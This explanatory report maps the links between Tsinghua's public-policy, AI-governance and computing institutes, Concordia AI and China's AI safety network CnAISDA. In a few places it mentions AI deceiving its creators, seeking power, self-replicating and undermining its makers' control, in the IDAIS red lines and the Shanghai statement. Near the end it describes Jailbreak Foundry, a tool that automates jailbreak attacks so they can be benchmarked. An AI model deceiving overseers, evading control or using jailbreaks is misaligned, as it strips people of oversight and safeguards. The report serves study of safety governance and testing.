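# How Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management works with other Tsinghua AI institutes and Concordia AI

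## Which organisations are involved, and who links them?

Several of Tsinghua University's schools and institutes work on artificial intelligence (AI). Some build AI systems, and others study AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and international agreements that governments and companies use to try to steer the technology and contain its risks. Tsinghua's governance work centres on the Institute for AI International Governance, whose dean, Xue Lan, is a scholar of science and technology policy. Xue and a few colleagues hold posts in more than one part of the university, and these posts are the most visible link between Tsinghua's policy scholars and its computer scientists.

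A professor who holds posts at two institutes may be the only connection between them. The institutes themselves have a relationship if they sign an agreement, run a project together or publish a report under both names.

### The organisations

Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) was founded in 2000 and was China's first graduate school of public policy, according to the school's *About SPPM*. Its staff teach master's and doctoral students, do research and advise on public affairs generally, so AI is one of many subjects they cover. Zhu Xufeng is the dean.

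Tsinghua approved the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) in April 2020, with Xue Lan as its head. Its researchers work on theoretical questions and policy needs in global AI governance, and aim to give "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in the field, according to I-AIIG's *Overview*. Much of the institute's activity is diplomatic. It hosts the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum and, according to I-AIIG, co-hosted an official side event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It also hosts a United Nations University hub on ethical and responsible AI (see *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub*, 2026).

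The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) works on computer science, quantum information and AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) in 2000, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, founded IIIS in 2011 and still leads it. The institute also trains elite students and, by its own count, had taught more than 600 undergraduates and 167 PhDs by January 2024.

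The Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) works with companies on applied AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded it in 2020. At its launch that December, he said its areas included transport, the Internet of Things and healthcare, according to Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020). AIR's *About Dean* now lists Yang Liu, a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, as dean, and AIR's *Research Team* lists Zhang as "Founding Dean". AIR (2025) congratulated "Dean Ya-Qin Zhang" on a government award in June 2025, so the handover must be fairly recent.

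Xue Lan is dean of Schwarzman College, which runs the Schwarzman Scholars programme, a master's degree taught in English. Most of the students come from outside China. The programme takes up to 200 students a year and gives each of them a scholarship, according to the College's profile of itself in its *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Xi Jinping and Barack Obama each wrote twice to congratulate the programme while both were in office.

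Concordia AI, led by Brian Tse, is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. It deals with the Tsinghua institutes as an outside body.

### Is I-AIIG part of the School of Public Policy and Management?

Tsinghua set up I-AIIG as a "university-level" research institution, not a department of SPPM, though the two share many people. In Chinese universities, "university-level" generally means that the university itself created the body, rather than one of its schools or departments. I-AIIG doesn't need to draw its people from any one school.

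Its governing board fits this reading. The chair, Yang Bin, is part of the university's central leadership. I-AIIG's *OpenAI former Head of Go-To-Market Zack Kass Visits Tsinghua University for Dialogue* (2026) describes him as Vice Chancellor of the Tsinghua University Council and a professor at the School of Economics and Management, rather than at SPPM. Tsinghua SPPM's *Management Team* lists a dean, a party secretary and their deputies, but not Xue Lan or I-AIIG's vice dean, Liang Zheng.

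SPPM and I-AIIG are linked mostly through people's careers. According to I-AIIG's *XUE Lan*, Xue was associate dean, executive associate dean and then dean of SPPM between 2000 and 2018. He became dean in 2008, according to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a biography on a Singaporean government website. He helped to run the School for its first eighteen years, but had been out of its leadership for about two years when Tsinghua approved I-AIIG. He seems to have remained a professor there. Tsinghua University's *Academic Committee*, the membership list of an advisory body at another Tsinghua institute, describes him as both a professor at SPPM and dean of Schwarzman Scholars.

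Liang Zheng is the firmer link because he currently holds posts at both SPPM and I-AIIG. I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng* lists him as a professor at SPPM and vice dean of I-AIIG, and I-AIIG's news from June 2026 repeats both titles. He is also deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, another Tsinghua research body. Its director is Xue Lan, so the same two men lead both that institute and I-AIIG. I-AIIG also lists a postdoctoral researcher affiliated with both I-AIIG and SPPM.

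Yang Bin also has a past link to SPPM. According to Integral Conversation's *Professor Yang Bin*, he was dean of the School before he became a Tsinghua vice president in 2014. That can't be right as it stands if Xue Lan was dean from 2008 to 2018. It is plausible that Yang was dean, but the order of events is doubtful.

SPPM and I-AIIG work closely together but appear to be separate bodies, as an event on 14 June 2026 illustrates. Zack Kass, formerly OpenAI's head of go-to-market (sales and commercial strategy), came to SPPM for a dialogue on AI before an audience of nearly 200. I-AIIG organised it jointly with the Center for Science and Technology Development and Governance, a Tsinghua centre directed by SPPM's dean, Zhu Xufeng. Zhu presided over the opening, and Xue and Liang joined Kass for the roundtable. The visitors then went to I-AIIG, where Yang Bin received them. If I-AIIG were a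 department of SPPM, it would hardly need to be listed as a co-organiser of an event in SPPM's own building.

### The shared posts

| Person | Post at I-AIIG | Other current posts at Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean | Dean of Schwarzman College; director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy |
| Liang Zheng | Vice dean | Professor at SPPM; deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy |
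| Xiao Qian | Vice dean | Deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy |
| Yang Bin | Chair of the governing board | Vice Chancellor of the University Council; professor at the School of Economics and Management |
| Andrew Yao | Chair of the academic committee | Dean of IIIS; dean of the College of AI |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Member of the academic committee | Founding dean of AIR; chair professor of AI science |

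Xue, Liang and Xiao run I-AIIG, and Yang's board oversees it. Yao and Zhang are instead linked to it through its academic committee. Much of what outsiders might infer about cooperation between the policy scholars and the computer scientists is based on that committee's membership list alone.

Besides Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, I-AIIG's Academic Committee includes the computer scientists Zhang Bo, Gao Wen, Dai Qionghai and Guo Yike, the engineer Gong Ke, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and has long warned about the dangers of AI.

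Chinese research institutes commonly have an academic committee (学术委员会) of senior scholars, often from outside the institute, who comment on its research plans, help judge the quality of its work and add to its reputation. The dean and vice deans, rather than the committee, normally manage staff and run projects. I-AIIG follows this pattern, listing its academic committee separately from its management team, its researchers and another committee for "strategic cooperation and development".

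A committee seat shows that someone agreed to advise, or at least to lend a name, but not that their home institution does research with I-AIIG. When Tsinghua opened an AI research institute under Zhang Bo in 2018, Yao and the Google executive Jeff Dean both took committee roles there to "offer support", as Boynton (2018) reported in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*. Dean's role didn't by itself make Google a research partner of the institute. The committee that Xue Lan chairs, where he is listed as an SPPM professor, has members from Kuwait University, the University of Cape Town and Oxford, but the list alone isn't evidence that those universities run research programmes with Tsinghua. The same caution applies to members who work nearby, even though they have more chances to work together. Proof of joint research would be a paper, grant or project involving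 people from both institutes.

Yao's case is the more interesting of the two because he chairs the committee. He is also clearly interested in the subject. The first news item on I-AIIG's page *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* reports a Chinese AI expert's warning about "existential risks" once large models start to deceive. The recent publications listed there include a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks, which he co-wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. This makes it more likely that he takes the role of chair seriously. However, the link is between Yao and I-AIIG, and his role as chair does not involve the work of the dozens of other researchers at IIIS.

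Yao could also pursue these questions through other institutions. Between 2018 and 2020 he set up several research institutes outside the university, including the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. In April 2024 Tsinghua established a College of AI under his leadership, and World Health Forum's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* lists him as dean of both the College and IIIS. The College's plans include a strand called "AI+", for the use of AI in other disciplines, and the College lists "AI security governance" among its topics, alongside medicine, vehicles and energy. A Tsinghua computer scientist who wants to work on governance can therefore do so under Yao without working with I-AIIG. It is too early to tell whether the College will compete with the policy scholars or recruit them.

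Zhang Ya-Qin's link is weaker. He is an ordinary member of the committee, and his academic background is in engineering. When he joined Tsinghua, the university announced a joint appointment in the School of Vehicle and Mobility and the Department of Computer Science and Technology. I-AIIG's *YA-QIN ZHANG* still lists his outdated title as dean of AIR. When he led AIR, one could say that the head of one institute advised the other. He is now on the committee as AIR's founder but no longer its dean, and any influence he has over AIR's work is informal. Yang Liu is not among the eight members named above.

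Judged by posts alone, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a Tsinghua research centre on international security, has closer ties to I-AIIG than either computing institute does. I-AIIG lists Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, as a vice dean. Xue Lan holds an advisory seat on CISS's academic committee, according to CISS's *XUE Lan*. An executive at both institutes can move staff time, invitations and money between them, which a committee member cannot do. I-AIIG's closest shared executives come from public policy and security studies rather than computer science, which suggests that it has more in common with those fields.

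### Schwarzman College and I-AIIG

As of November 2026, Xue Lan heads both. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), from July, lists him as dean of both, as does *专访薛澜* (2026), an interview published on 20 November by the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道.

Because Xue leads both Schwarzman College and I-AIIG, he could in principle send the College's students to I-AIIG as research assistants, or have I-AIIG's staff teach at the College. He is well placed to do this because his network extends far beyond the campus. HKU lists him as a counsellor of the State Council (China's cabinet), chair of the national expert committee on AI governance and a member of a UN committee of experts on public administration. But these are also personal appointments, and they aren't tied to either of his institutes.

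The College teaches a course on the ethics and governance of AI that covers surveillance, large models, brain-computer interfaces, driverless cars and arms control. One of the course's stated aims is to help students "prevent potential and existential risks". The course description mentions no role for I-AIIG or SPPM.

The College's public talks look much the same. On 22 May 2025 Fabrizio Hochschild-Drummond, a former UN under-secretary-general, spoke there on international AI governance, which is I-AIIG's own subject. The sign-up notice, Schwarzman College's *International AI Governance*, offered 100 seats to students and staff of Tsinghua and Peking University and named no partner institute. On 10 April 2026 the investor and former Google China president Kai-Fu Lee came for a conversation on AI and global leadership. The invitation, Schwarzman College's *AI in a Multipolar World*, presents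 it as the College's own event. There is no more involvement in the other direction. Xue took part in the June 2026 dialogue with Kass under both of his titles, but Schwarzman College was not among the organisers.

Xue Lan is the only publicly documented link between Schwarzman College and I-AIIG. Informal contact between the two is very likely, given who runs them, and they may well have held a joint seminar without advertising it.

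## What have the policy scholars done with Yao's and Zhang's institutes?

Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have spoken at the same forum, co-written a paper in *Science* and signed several of the same statements on AI safety. Nearly all of this is cooperation between individuals, and their institutes have done much less together. I-AIIG and IIIS have co-hosted at least one event, but there is no clear sign of a joint research project between I-AIIG or SPPM and either AIR or IIIS.

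### The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum

I-AIIG launched the forum on 18 December 2020, with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as international supporter. Tsinghua University reported that Xue, Yao and Zhang all spoke, but not what they argued. The keynote speakers at the opening ceremony were a UN under-secretary-general, the head of the International Telecommunication Union and representatives of three Chinese ministries.

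Yao spoke again in 2021, and Xue gave a keynote in the main plenary session. *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021), in China Daily, reported Yao's argument that research on AI theory should turn to powerful algorithms, computing power and privacy protection, and that a "balanced and inclusive" system of governance would make AI more useful and more secure. Yao had worked on privacy himself. In 1982 he set out the problem of secure computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data.

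The forum has since become a travelling event that Tsinghua runs with universities abroad and in Hong Kong. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Outcome Report* page lists a report for every edition from 2021 to 2025. The 2023 edition took place in Hong Kong, where Concordia AI ran a sub-forum. It is unclear whether Yao or Zhang spoke at the 2022 or 2023 edition.

The National University of Singapore (NUS), Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) convened the 2024 forum in Singapore on 2 and 3 December. It had nine panels and 53 panellists, according to Koh, Norhashim and colleagues' *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024*. Xue gave a keynote on how to divide the work of international governance. He said that the bodies involved differ in legitimacy, inclusiveness, effectiveness and scientific grounding, so a coordinated system should let each do what it does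 best. He then released recommendations that I-AIIG had drafted. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024 Opens* (2024) lists I-AIIG and Concordia AI among the partners that chaired panels, but not AIR or IIIS.

In November 2025 the forum moved to the University of Melbourne, which joined the three earlier hosts. The theme was "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?", and nearly 100 experts took part in a plenary session and seven panels. Xue chaired the plenary, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025 Opens* (2025). Neither that account nor Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* mentions Yao or Zhang. There was no clear sign of a 2026 edition by early December, although the last two took place in late November and early December.

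Yao and Zhang helped to launch the forum, but they were not among the main speakers in Singapore or Melbourne. I-AIIG still invites scientists and engineers, and it can get technical expertise for its main event without going through Tsinghua's computing institutes. Three other members of its academic committee have had prominent roles: Guo Yike gave a keynote in 2024, Stuart Russell spoke in the 2025 plenary, and Gong Ke took part in both years. In Melbourne, Russell warned that AI models had become harder to predict and verify, and he suggested regulating the riskiest systems much as governments regulate medicines and nuclear power.

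### The *Science* paper and the Singapore Consensus

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* had three Tsinghua authors: Yao, Xue and Zhang. *Science* published it in May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul.

The paper warned that companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own, while safety research and regulation lagged far behind. It asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It called on governments to set up expert regulators that could act quickly, and to make developers show that their systems were safe rather than leave regulators to prove that they were dangerous. It also proposed rules that would tighten automatically when models reached certain levels of ability. For exceptionally capable future systems, it said governments should be ready to license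 development, restrict how much the systems could do without human control, and halt development until adequate safeguards existed.

Those are strong proposals for a counsellor of China's State Council to put his name to, and they show that Xue shared at least the broad concerns of Yao and Zhang. They are weaker evidence of how the three work together. The policy paper is short and has 25 authors, so some may have done little more than comment on drafts. The publicity also presented the three as coming from different fields. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* grouped Xue with legal scholars and social scientists, and Zhang with computer vision researchers.

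A year later, Xue and Zhang were again co-authors, both among the first eight names on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj et al., 2025). The paper grew out of a conference in Singapore and sorts safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. This is also a large international document, and Tsinghua did not organise it.

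### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings where Chinese and Western scientists draft and sign a joint statement on severe AI risks. Yao and Zhang founded the series in 2023 with Bengio and Russell. Xue joined at the second meeting.

| Meeting | Organisers | Yao | Zhang | Xue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation, as partners of the four founders | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
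| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute | Signed | Unclear | Signed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Signed | Signed | Unclear |

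The first meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to Tsinghua AIR. The participants published their statement on 31 October, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit. They asked governments to make developers register models above a certain level of ability and submit to independent audits. They also proposed "red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The participants said developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share later proposed in the *Science* paper. Zhang called it "crucial" that governments and companies invest heavily in safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

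The group drew up the red lines in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The scientists then presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) credits the meeting to the "Institute of Wisdom", evidently a mistranslation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Chinese name.

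The Venice statement was about enforcement. Before releasing a powerful model, its developer would have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to persuade other scientists that the design is safe, as engineers in other dangerous industries already do. National safety authorities would agree on emergency plans and a system for reporting accidents. The signatories also wanted research on verification, so that one country could check another's claims about its AI.

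Xue and Yao both signed the Venice statement, though Xue took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Zhang attended in person, but it is unclear whether he signed. IDAIS's participant profiles list him as a Venice signatory, while the list under the statement in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* omits him. Because he helped found the series, the omission is more likely a clerical error than a sign of disagreement.

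By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the participants believed that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety testing before and after release, systems designed to be safe from the start, and red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. This meeting drew more widely than the others on the organisations in this report. Yao, Zhang and Xue signed, as did Brian Tse of Concordia AI, IIIS vice dean Xu Wei and IIIS assistant professor He Tianxing. He Tianxing had also signed in Venice, so the dean isn't the only person at IIIS interested in these questions.

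The London meeting, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on the misuse of AI by people. The participants predicted that individuals and small groups with very limited resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was "not far behind". They asked governments to agree with developers on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a binding legal agreement. They also asked for identity checks for users of the most dangerous models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the statement in full, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang as signatories, but neither mentions Xue.

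None of these meetings was a Tsinghua project. The main organiser since Venice has been the Safe AI Forum, an independent organisation that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded and that takes no money from AI companies. Yao leads another IDAIS organiser, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, but it is outside the university. Participants sign as individuals, and their job titles appear below their names only to identify them. The signatures of Xue and Zhang therefore don't commit their institutes, I-AIIG and AIR, to the red lines.

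The signatures have some value as evidence. Drafting a common text over two or three days takes more effort than giving consecutive speeches, and Xue has returned to a series that two of his university's computer scientists founded. The three men must know each other's views on AI risk well. But the delegation Heide brought to Tsinghua in March 2026 visited Yao's College of AI for a joint seminar on safety, and IIIS's account of the visit doesn't mention I-AIIG.

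### Are there any joint research projects?

AIR appears to have no published agreement, grant or research programme with either I-AIIG or SPPM. It publicises its partnerships, so it would probably have announced a formal one with the policy scholars. For example, it has announced a joint research centre on large models with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and in June 2024 it signed an agreement to train doctoral students jointly with Qiuzhen College, Tsinghua's elite mathematics college. According to AIR, that was its first joint doctoral programme with another part of the university, so it had none with SPPM during its first three and a half years. An occasional paper by junior staff from both sides would be much easier to miss.

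IIIS is somewhat closer to I-AIIG. The two institutes were among the co-hosts of a closed-door dialogue on AI safety and critical infrastructure on 18 July 2026, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). This is a firmer tie than a shared signature because the institutes themselves were named as co-hosts, but a third body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), organised the event. There is no sign of a joint research project between IIIS and I-AIIG or SPPM, though smaller collaborations may exist.

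The division of labour may explain some of this. Computer scientists at AIR and IIIS build and test systems, and mostly publish for other computer scientists. I-AIIG writes recommendations for governments and the UN, and a technical co-author may add little to a report on how international bodies should divide their work. This explanation is weaker for subjects such as AI agent safety, where policy depends heavily on what the systems can do and how well anyone can test them.

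### I-AIIG's own forum in Shanghai

I-AIIG held a much larger public event, with more than 300 attendees, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) on the morning of that same day in July. It organised the event with the International AI Governance Association and the UN University hub that I-AIIG hosts, and neither computing institute was a partner. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026) also lists Huawei as co-organiser, and the Chinese offices of UNDP and UNICEF among the supporters.

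Xue presented a consultation draft of the World AI Capacity Index, which compares 92 countries. The index defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It covers the creation of knowledge, the spread of technology, the value that results, strategic governance, regulatory capacity and the ability to learn and adapt. The index combines AI development and AI governance, which most rankings of this kind treat separately. This lets Xue's team compare the two within each country, and they found that development had outpaced governance in many countries. I-AIIG released the draft for comment, so these results could still change.

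At the forum, SPPM's dean, Zhu Xufeng, launched version 1.0 of an *Agent Safety Governance Framework*, which covers how to assess what AI agents can do, classify the threats they pose and choose a policy response. Liang Zheng introduced a series of I-AIIG studies on how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and transport. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) lists no speakers from AIR or IIIS, although transport is one of AIR's main fields and Yao's team was working on safety tests for frontier AI. Zhang Chao, the Tsinghua engineer on the panel about China's experience, came from the Department of Electronic Engineering.

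## What part do the Tsinghua institutes play in China's AI safety association?

Tsinghua University is the hub of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Eight Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study, test or coordinate work on the risks of advanced AI. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao presented it together in Paris, and I-AIIG and IIIS have since co-hosted one of its workshops. CnAISDA is the clearest case of Tsinghua's policy scholars and computer scientists cooperating as institutions, but they have mostly held meetings under its name.

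### Why a network and not a new agency?

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the summit's declaration but had no such institute. A year later the US government convened an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The ten initial members did not include China, though some Chinese experts joined individual meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). CISS, Tsinghua's security research centre, published a preview of the San Francisco meeting, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), which covered the plans for testing frontier models.

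By then several Chinese groups wanted the role. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a national one. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led an institute for the city of Beijing. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety "supervision and regulation system", but didn't name a body to run it.

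Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, think a network spared the government from picking one of these groups. They think it also let the members keep their own staff and independence while giving them a common name to use with foreign counterparts. There were precedents in Canada, France and India, which had each spread the job among existing institutions.

Three of the eight founders are universities or research institutes: Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three more are state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads. The other two, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), are think tanks under the industry ministry.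 Zeng's Beijing institute is not a member, although Zeng is one of CnAISDA's listed experts. Concordia AI is not listed as a founder.

Tsinghua joined as a university. I-AIIG and IIIS therefore take part through Tsinghua's membership, and neither is a founder in its own right.

The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. "Network" also describes what they built more accurately than "Association" does.

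### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA had an English-only website by 6 February 2025. It held its launch on 11 February, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, headed by Yao, and I-AIIG, headed by Xue, organised the event. More than 150 people registered on site, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

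Xue, who chaired the meeting, said CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent the Chinese side in dealings with institutes elsewhere. He linked it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles China published in 2023.

Yao, speaking as a scientist, pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign of how fast AI was moving, since it had just shown that a strong model could be developed cheaply. He said that Chinese research on safety was growing too, and that there was now a good basis for working with other countries. When someone in the audience asked about developing countries, he suggested sending their students and scholars to train in places where AI was more advanced.

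Four of the eight speakers whom I-AIIG singles out came from Tsinghua. They included Shen Weixing, a law professor who described China's plans for AI legislation, and Tang Jie, a computer scientist who discussed how close AI was to thinking like a human. The foreign guests included Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute. He argued that governments should require powerful AI to pass safety tests before release, as they already do for drugs.

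Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, introduced CnAISDA at a different event in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). She also wrote about it in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. She said it had government support and urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, who fears that anyone could misuse a powerful model once its developer has released it. She replied that openness makes problems easier to find.

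AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Fu as CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, but CnAISDA's website didn't mention her in June 2025. The same three authors' earlier Carnegie paper identifies her as the leader of CISS, but CISS (2025) named Da Wei as its director in April 2025. Her influence probably comes more from her standing as a diplomat than from any current post.

At the launch, CnAISDA also shared a document with six proposals. The members wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, with the safety institutes exchanging good practice alongside it. They proposed joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. They also wanted scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The remaining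 proposals were to share more information on safety standards, form international panels of experts to identify and assess risks, and help developing countries.

The thresholds are the most striking part, because they imply that someone would measure a model's abilities and give a warning at an agreed point. But the members didn't propose a level or say who would measure it. The Chinese version has no word for "thresholds" and asks instead for early warnings about such systems (进行预警). Much of the text overlaps with statements that Yao and Xue had already signed at IDAIS meetings, though this time they were putting it forward on behalf of a Chinese body.

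### How central is Tsinghua?

CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua. DigiChina found that its website listed ten experts but didn't name a director or describe what each expert did. The ten include Yao, Xue and Xu Wei, the vice dean of IIIS. Singer and colleagues conclude that Tsinghua is the "intellectual and organizational nucleus" of CnAISDA, and suggest that people from Tsinghua could form part of a secretariat if CnAISDA created one.

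The organisers of CnAISDA's events are better evidence of the institutes' role than its address, since any network needs a postal address. I-AIIG helped to run the launch, and three of the four co-hosts of the July 2026 workshop were Tsinghua institutes. I-AIIG also publishes accounts of CnAISDA's events on its website. It appears to do much of CnAISDA's secretarial work, although neither body has said so.

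Yao holds senior posts at two of the association's eight founders, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The two institutions also do research together. Xu Wei and researchers from Qi Zhi contributed to a March 2025 paper on whether AI agents would make catastrophic decisions.

CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have their own testing programmes and links to government, and are unlikely to need Tsinghua's permission to use them. Tsinghua's role in the association therefore does not mean that it controls the other members.

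### What CnAISDA has done since

Its first big public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC on 26 July 2025. No earlier WAIC had devoted one of its main sessions to AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Yao, Xue, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

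At the plenary, CAICT also led the release of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, together with representatives of Tsinghua and two other members, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). These updated the commitments that 17 companies had made in December 2024, such as keeping a dedicated safety team and testing models for dangers. The new version added a promise to take part in international discussions and put slightly more weight on preventing frontier risks, without defining them. Concordia AI counted five new signatories alongside the original 17, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, one of the original group, was missing from the second round. CAICT cannot enforce the commitments.

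Contacts with foreign organisations often go through I-AIIG. On 6 March 2026 it hosted Fynn Heide and colleagues from the Safe AI Forum, the main IDAIS organiser. Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian attended for I-AIIG, along with experts from CnAISDA and CAICT, according to I-AIIG (2026). Chen Tianhao, an associate professor at SPPM, presented research on how to govern AI that imitates people. The visitors discussed ways to regulate frontier AI under existing rules and how countries could check that others were following an agreement on extreme risks.

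This was I-AIIG's meeting, and people from CnAISDA took part. Some foreign visits on the same subjects don't seem to involve CnAISDA. When the UK National Committee on China came to discuss frontier risks in December 2025, Xue chaired the discussion as dean of I-AIIG, and I-AIIG (2025) described it as a visit to the institute. The two bodies are hard to tell apart from outside, and people inside them may not think much about the distinction either.

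### The workshop of July 2026

The strongest evidence that I-AIIG and IIIS work together is the closed-door workshop they co-hosted on 18 July 2026, during WAIC. The other two co-hosts were CISS and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from the United States, Britain, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG.

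Yao opened the workshop by naming three kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The published account doesn't explain these terms. The second presumably refers to AI agents that work for long periods without supervision and drift away from what people want. The third probably means that people who rely on AI will get worse at thinking for themselves. Yao argued that countries could build trust through open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat.

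Three talks followed. Xu Wei spoke on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI models. Xue spoke on measuring countries' AI capability, the subject of the index he had presented at I-AIIG's public forum that morning. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for safety, a scale normally used to grade how well developed an organisation's practices are.

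IIIS's tests of models could complement the assessments of countries by Xue's team, because a government that wants to regulate AI agents needs to know both what the agents can do and whether its regulators can keep up. But nothing in the account of the workshop suggests that the two teams share data or methods, or that Xue's index uses IIIS's test results.

### What do IIIS's safety tests measure?

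Yao described his team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, but the workshop account doesn't include the benchmarks' names. Xu Wei's group and its collaborators have published several tests that could be part of this work.

The closest match is Jailbreak Foundry, which automates tests of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request so that a model ignores its safety training. Researchers constantly publish new jailbreaks but test them on different models under different conditions, so the results are hard to compare. Jailbreak Foundry uses AI agents to read a paper, write code for the attack it describes and check the code. It then runs every attack under the same conditions. According to IIIS, it has reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. Their success rates differed from those in the original papers by an average of 0.26 percentage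 points. The researchers then tried all 30 on ten leading models. Yao recommended this sort of repeatable, automated testing.

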